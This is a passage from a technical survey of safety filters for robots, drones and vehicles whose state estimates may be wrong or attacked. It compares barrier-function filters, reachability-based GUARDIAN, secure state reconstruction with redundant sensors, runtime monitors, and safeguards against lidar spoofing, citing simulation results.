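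Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances itself. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave its safe range, while the new one kept it inside. The new filter also worked when a learned model estimated position and tilt from camera images, but the largest estimation error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for. Dean and colleagues also estimated the constants $L_a$ and $L_b$ from slopes between grid points, which can give values that are too low. The simulation shows that the filter helps, but it doesn't prove that this Segway is safe.

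Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, proposed a filter that engineers can build without knowing $\epsilon$. One version of its condition is

$$a(\hat x)+b(\hat x)\,u\ \ge\ \gamma_1\lVert b(\hat x)\rVert+\gamma_2\lVert b(\hat x)\rVert^2 .$$

A false reading makes the filter choose a slightly wrong action, and the harm from that action is proportional to $\lVert b\rVert$, so the margin also grows with $\lVert b\rVert$. The system stays in its original safe region if the error is below a certain size, but with a larger error it is guaranteed only to stay within a larger region. If $\gamma_1+\gamma_2=0.05$, the cart again follows $v\le\tfrac12(\hat d-2.1)$, so an error of 0.2 metres can bring it as close as 1.9 metres.

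This type of filter exists for any system that has an ordinary barrier function, provided the actuators have no limits. Engineers still need to know the size of the error to work out which region the guarantee covers. Because that region is larger than the original one, the guarantee is of little use to a pedestrian standing at the original boundary.

Nanayakkara and colleagues tested a modified filter, with parameters $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, on a simulated vehicle in a corridor. False readings always made the vehicle appear closer to the middle than it was. The ordinary filter failed at an error of 0.1, while the modified filter, with suitable parameter values, kept the vehicle inside the corridor at larger errors. Setting both parameters to 2 made the vehicle stay near the middle and stop following its planned path. Very large values can reduce the error the filter can tolerate, because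 it then reacts too sharply to small changes in the readings.

### Where does the error bound come from?

In a camera-based system, the filter needs a limit on the error in the estimated position, not on the change to each pixel. A limit measured on ordinary images, like the one in Lin and colleagues' aircraft proof, doesn't cover deliberately altered or unfamiliar images.

Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, widen the margin when the estimate seems more uncertain. One way to measure uncertainty is to train several networks and see how much their estimates differ. If the worst error in the calibration data was 2 metres per unit of uncertainty, an image with an uncertainty of 0.3 gets a margin of 0.6 metres. This method kept a model racing car and a four-legged robot safe in simulations with unfamiliar sensor data, but there is no proof that it guarantees safety. Yun and Azizan also drop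 unusual calibration cases to keep the margin from becoming huge. These include cases where the estimate was wrong but the uncertainty was almost zero, which an attacker would try to produce.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, instead calculate the limit with neural network verification while the system runs. At each step, their filter does the following:

1. It takes the altered reading and considers every true reading within $\epsilon$ of it.
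2. It bounds the network's estimates for all those readings and adds the network's known error on unaltered ones. The resulting box $\bar X$ contains the true state.
3. It checks whether the proposed action $u$ is safe for every state in the box. If not, it picks the action with the best worst case.

The check uses a value function $V$ from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computed in advance. Here $V(x)$ is negative if disturbances can force a failure from $x$ whatever the controller does. With $F(s,u,w)$ for the next state under a disturbance $w$, the filter passes the proposed action if

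$$\Phi(\bar X,u)=\min_{s\in\bar X,\;w}V\big(F(s,u,w)\big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The safety proof rests on two assumptions. First, $V$ must be smooth near the edge of the safe region, and nearby states there must share a safe steering direction. Engineers can check this in advance. Second, the attack and the network's own error must be small enough that, whenever the filter intervenes, all the at-risk states in the box lie in a single area with a shared safe steering direction. The filter must check this while running, because the size of the box depends on the image.

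For an aircraft on a runway, whether steering right helps depends on which edges the box of possible states touches. If the box touches only the left edge, steering right helps in every state at risk. If it touches both edges, steering right keeps the aircraft on the runway in some states and takes it off in others.

Under these assumptions, the aircraft stays safe even when no action is provably safe for the whole box. The true state started out safe, so some steering command keeps it safe. If that command is a gentle right turn, a full right turn is at least as good. This argument holds only for a single control input, which can either increase or decrease.

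Rober and colleagues tested the filter on the taxiing aircraft from the previous section, whose network now received images of 8 by 16 pixels. An attack that changed each pixel value by up to 0.021 steered the unfiltered aircraft off the runway, but the filtered aircraft stayed on it from the same start. Each step took about 0.03 seconds to compute, which is within the controller's 0.1-second interval. At one point the box extended past the runway's edge and the filter ordered a full right turn. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 paths that fitted the readings, and all stayed on the runway.

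In a second test, a vehicle located itself by its distances from four landmarks. The readings could be off by 0.05, and the attack made the vehicle appear closer to the centre of its permitted area than it was. An ordinary reachability filter let some vehicles leave the area, while the new filter kept them all inside. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, the same reading error caused larger position errors in some places, and the new filter was more conservative there.

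### When no single action suits every possible state

The barrier methods do worse when errors are large. Rober and colleagues compared them with GUARDIAN on a system with one variable that had to stay between −1 and 1. A reading error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.4 near the lower limit but by only about 0.02 near the upper limit. Nanayakkara and colleagues' filter kept the same large distance from both limits, and Dean and colleagues' filter was also more cautious than GUARDIAN. A version that adapts $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ was less cautious but broke the lower limit.

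At an error of 0.2, the filters based on $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ guaranteed only a larger region, and the condition of Dean and colleagues left no permitted action at some steps. GUARDIAN still worked, but its own team ran the comparison, and the system suits their method because its box rarely comes close to both limits at once.

Obstacles are harder because the vehicle can pass on either side. In August, the same group simulated a vehicle with an obstacle between it and its goal (Rober, Jia and How, 2026, *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*). If the vehicle might be slightly left or slightly right of the obstacle's centre, no direction is best for both positions. GUARDIAN's assumptions fail here, and the vehicle often got stuck in front of the obstacle and sometimes hit it.

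Their new filter uses the worst value of $a$ over all possible states but takes $b$ only at the estimate:

$$\min_{s\in\bar X}a(s)+b(\hat x)\,u\ \ge\ 0.$$

The filter can then commit to one side. The remaining risk is that the action affects the margin differently in the true state than in the estimated one. The filter can check afterwards whether the margin it kept covers the largest possible difference. If it does, the action was provably safe. A faster version replaces the minimum with a neural network's output but has no safety guarantee.

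The next table gives results for a simulated drone with 12 state variables, from 1,000 runs per filter and error level. GUARDIAN is missing because its grid can't handle 12 dimensions.

| Filter | Unsafe runs at error 0.1 (%) | Unsafe runs at error 0.3 (%) | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 0.1 | 17.7 | 0.47 |
| Robust barrier, both $\gamma$ = 0.2 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 0.51 |
| Robust barrier, both $\gamma$ = 1 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.59 |
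| Robust barrier, adaptive $\gamma$ | 0.0 | 15.7 | 0.54 |
| One action for all possible states | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.28 |
| Worst $a$, estimated $b$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.27 |
| Learned version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.57 |

The errors were random offsets that stayed constant during a run. No attacker chose them, so the zeros say little about deliberate manipulation.

The team also tested the learned version on a four-legged robot that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18 per cent, and added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten trials with the learned version and in seven of ten with the ordinary filter. This is encouraging, but chance could explain the difference.

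### When some sensors can report anything

A margin for small errors doesn't protect against a distance sensor frozen at 8 metres, so the defence has to come from other sensors. Suppose a cart has two distance sensors that read 8 and 3 metres, and an attacker controls at most one of them. Either reading could be right, so the filter has to apply the speed limit for the shorter distance, which is 0.5 metres per second.

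In linear systems with up to $k$ false sensors, several states may fit the data unless the remaining readings would still determine the state after any $2k$ sensors were removed. Tan and colleagues add that only finitely many states fit if the remaining readings would determine the state after any $k$ sensors were removed. With less redundancy, infinitely many states may fit.

The search for these states, called secure state reconstruction, also uses the history of readings and commands. If a cart has been moving for 2 seconds, a position sensor that shows no movement must be wrong. A sensor that always reads 1 metre too high passes this test because its readings change as they should.

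The simplest algorithm tries every possible group of $k$ false sensors, keeps the states that fit the remaining data, and requires an action that is safe for all of them. There are 462 such groups when 5 of 11 sensors are false, and 15,504 when 5 of 20 are. Tan and colleagues speed this up by splitting the system into independent parts and using voting to find the possible values of each. They add up the worst values, even if no single attack could produce that combination. In a simulation with 5 false sensors out of 11, their method kept an unstable system safe with a larger buffer than the exact method.

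*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) also allows for ordinary sensor noise, which turns each possible state into a small region. The team flew a drone inside a square with 6-metre sides. The filter had two copies of each position and velocity reading, and the attack altered one copy of the sideways position.

| Attack on one position reading | Ordinary filter | Secure filter |
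|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 metres | Left the square | Safe |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.75 metres | Safe | Safe |
| Multiplied by 0.25 | Left the square | Safe |
| Shifted by 1.5 metres | Left the square | Safe |

With the shifted reading, the drone stayed farther from the right-hand boundary. This fits the theory. A constant shift is consistent with the drone's motion, so the filter has to keep both possible positions inside the square, which means the true position must stay at least 1.5 metres from that boundary.

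The two copies came from the same flight computer, and software altered one of them. The flights therefore tested the filter but not whether two real sensors would fail independently. One false GPS signal could reach two receivers on the same drone, which would violate the assumption that at most one reading is false.

The proof also assumes that the filter can always find a permitted action, but some attacks leave no such action. For example, one sensor may show a drone near the left boundary and moving left, while another shows it near the right boundary and moving right. Braking in the first case would mean accelerating towards the boundary in the second. In the experiments, the drone received a command to stop whenever the filter found no permitted action.

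### Following a formula with conflicting sensors

Some tasks require more than always staying inside a boundary, such as visiting one area and then another while avoiding a third. *Abstraction-Free Control Synthesis to Satisfy Temporal Logic Constraints under Sensor Faults and Attacks* (Niu, Li and Clark, 2022) handles these tasks by splitting the temporal logic formula that specifies the task into a sequence of subtasks. Each subtask requires the system to reach one region and avoid another, and barrier conditions enforce both requirements. The formulas apply to the estimated state and its uncertainty, so they can limit the estimated probability of being in a forbidden area.

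For each group of sensors that an attacker might control, the system keeps a state estimate that ignores those sensors. If some action satisfies the conditions for all the estimates, the controller uses it. Otherwise, it looks for estimates that differ by more than a set threshold.

Suppose a robot has position sensors A, B and C, and the estimate from B and C conflicts with the one from A and C. The controller then computes a third estimate from C alone. If the estimate from B and C agrees with this third estimate and the one from A and C doesn't, the controller discards the one from A and C. This works only if C is accurate enough by itself.

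Niu and colleagues prove that the system completes its task with probability one if the estimation errors stay below certain limits. The proof also assumes that the attacker chooses one group of sensors from a known list and doesn't switch groups during the attack. In a simulation with two wheeled robots, their controller satisfied the formula that specifies the task, and a baseline controller did not.

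### Monitoring the formula during a run

A runtime monitor scores an STL formula during a run and raises an alarm when the formula fails or is about to fail. Niu and colleagues point out that false measurements prevent a system from evaluating its formula correctly. Running the monitor on a separate computer doesn't help if it receives the same false data.

To avoid being deceived, the monitor needs a set of states guaranteed to contain the true one, which can come from verified bounds on a network's estimate or from redundant sensors. The monitor can use this set to calculate the lowest and highest possible score of each predicate, then combine them with the usual minimum and maximum rules. For "not", it negates both ends of the range and swaps them. If the final range includes zero, the result is unknown, as in RampoNN's search.

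Suppose a cart within 3.5 metres of a wall must slow almost to a halt within 2 seconds. If the sensor reads 3.6 metres and may be off by up to 0.2 metres, the true distance could be anywhere from 3.4 to 3.8 metres, so the score for "closer than 3.5 metres" lies between −0.3 and 0.1. Because the score could be positive, the monitor has to start its 2-second clock, even though the reading is above 3.5 metres.

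With redundant sensors, the monitor should keep a separate record for each possible history. Otherwise it has the same problem with "eventually" as the reachable sets. Suppose one sensor places a cart in a gate only at second 1 and another only at second 2. The cart passed the gate whichever sensor is correct, but a monitor that used the worse reading at each moment would miss this.

Timing also matters, because the cart that needs 1 metre to stop can no longer avoid a violation even before its distance falls to 2 metres. To prevent the violation, a monitor has to predict where the possible states will lead, as a filter does, and treat "unknown" as a reason to act.

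### The cost of caution

An attacker can exploit this caution. If the attacker makes one of the cart's two distance sensors read 2 metres, the filter has to stop the cart, wherever the cart is. The attacker can no longer cause a crash but can still prevent the cart from doing its job. Stopping is harmless for a drone hovering inside a square but dangerous for a car on a motorway.

Emergency braking in cars is the simplest case of this choice. Ganiuly and colleagues, whose simulated lidar attacks caused collisions by hiding the car in front, also inserted cars that weren't there. These false cars triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of motorway runs, whereas in normal driving the brake had engaged only for real hazards. None of the runs ended in a collision with a false car, but braking hard for no reason risks a collision from behind.

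They then added three safeguards:

- The brake engages only if an obstacle appears in three consecutive lidar frames. This cut false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent.
- The braking force can't change too abruptly. This stopped the car from repeatedly braking and accelerating in 78.5 per cent of the runs where it had done so.
- The car slows down when detections become unstable. This cut collisions with hidden cars from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent and made journeys 6.8 per cent longer.

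The first safeguard also delays braking for real obstacles. At ten frames a second, the third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time. The safeguard stops working if the attacker keeps the false car visible for longer. In 72.6 per cent of the false braking events, the false car lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so the result depends partly on how brief the simulated attacks were.

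Together, the three safeguards reduced collisions across all the scenarios by 68.9 per cent. They need little computation and no access to the raw lidar data, but unlike the filters with proofs, they guarantee no limit on what an attacker can do. They also have no second source for the missing car's position. Slowing down gives the brake more time once the car reappears, but the brake cannot respond to the car while the attacker keeps it hidden.
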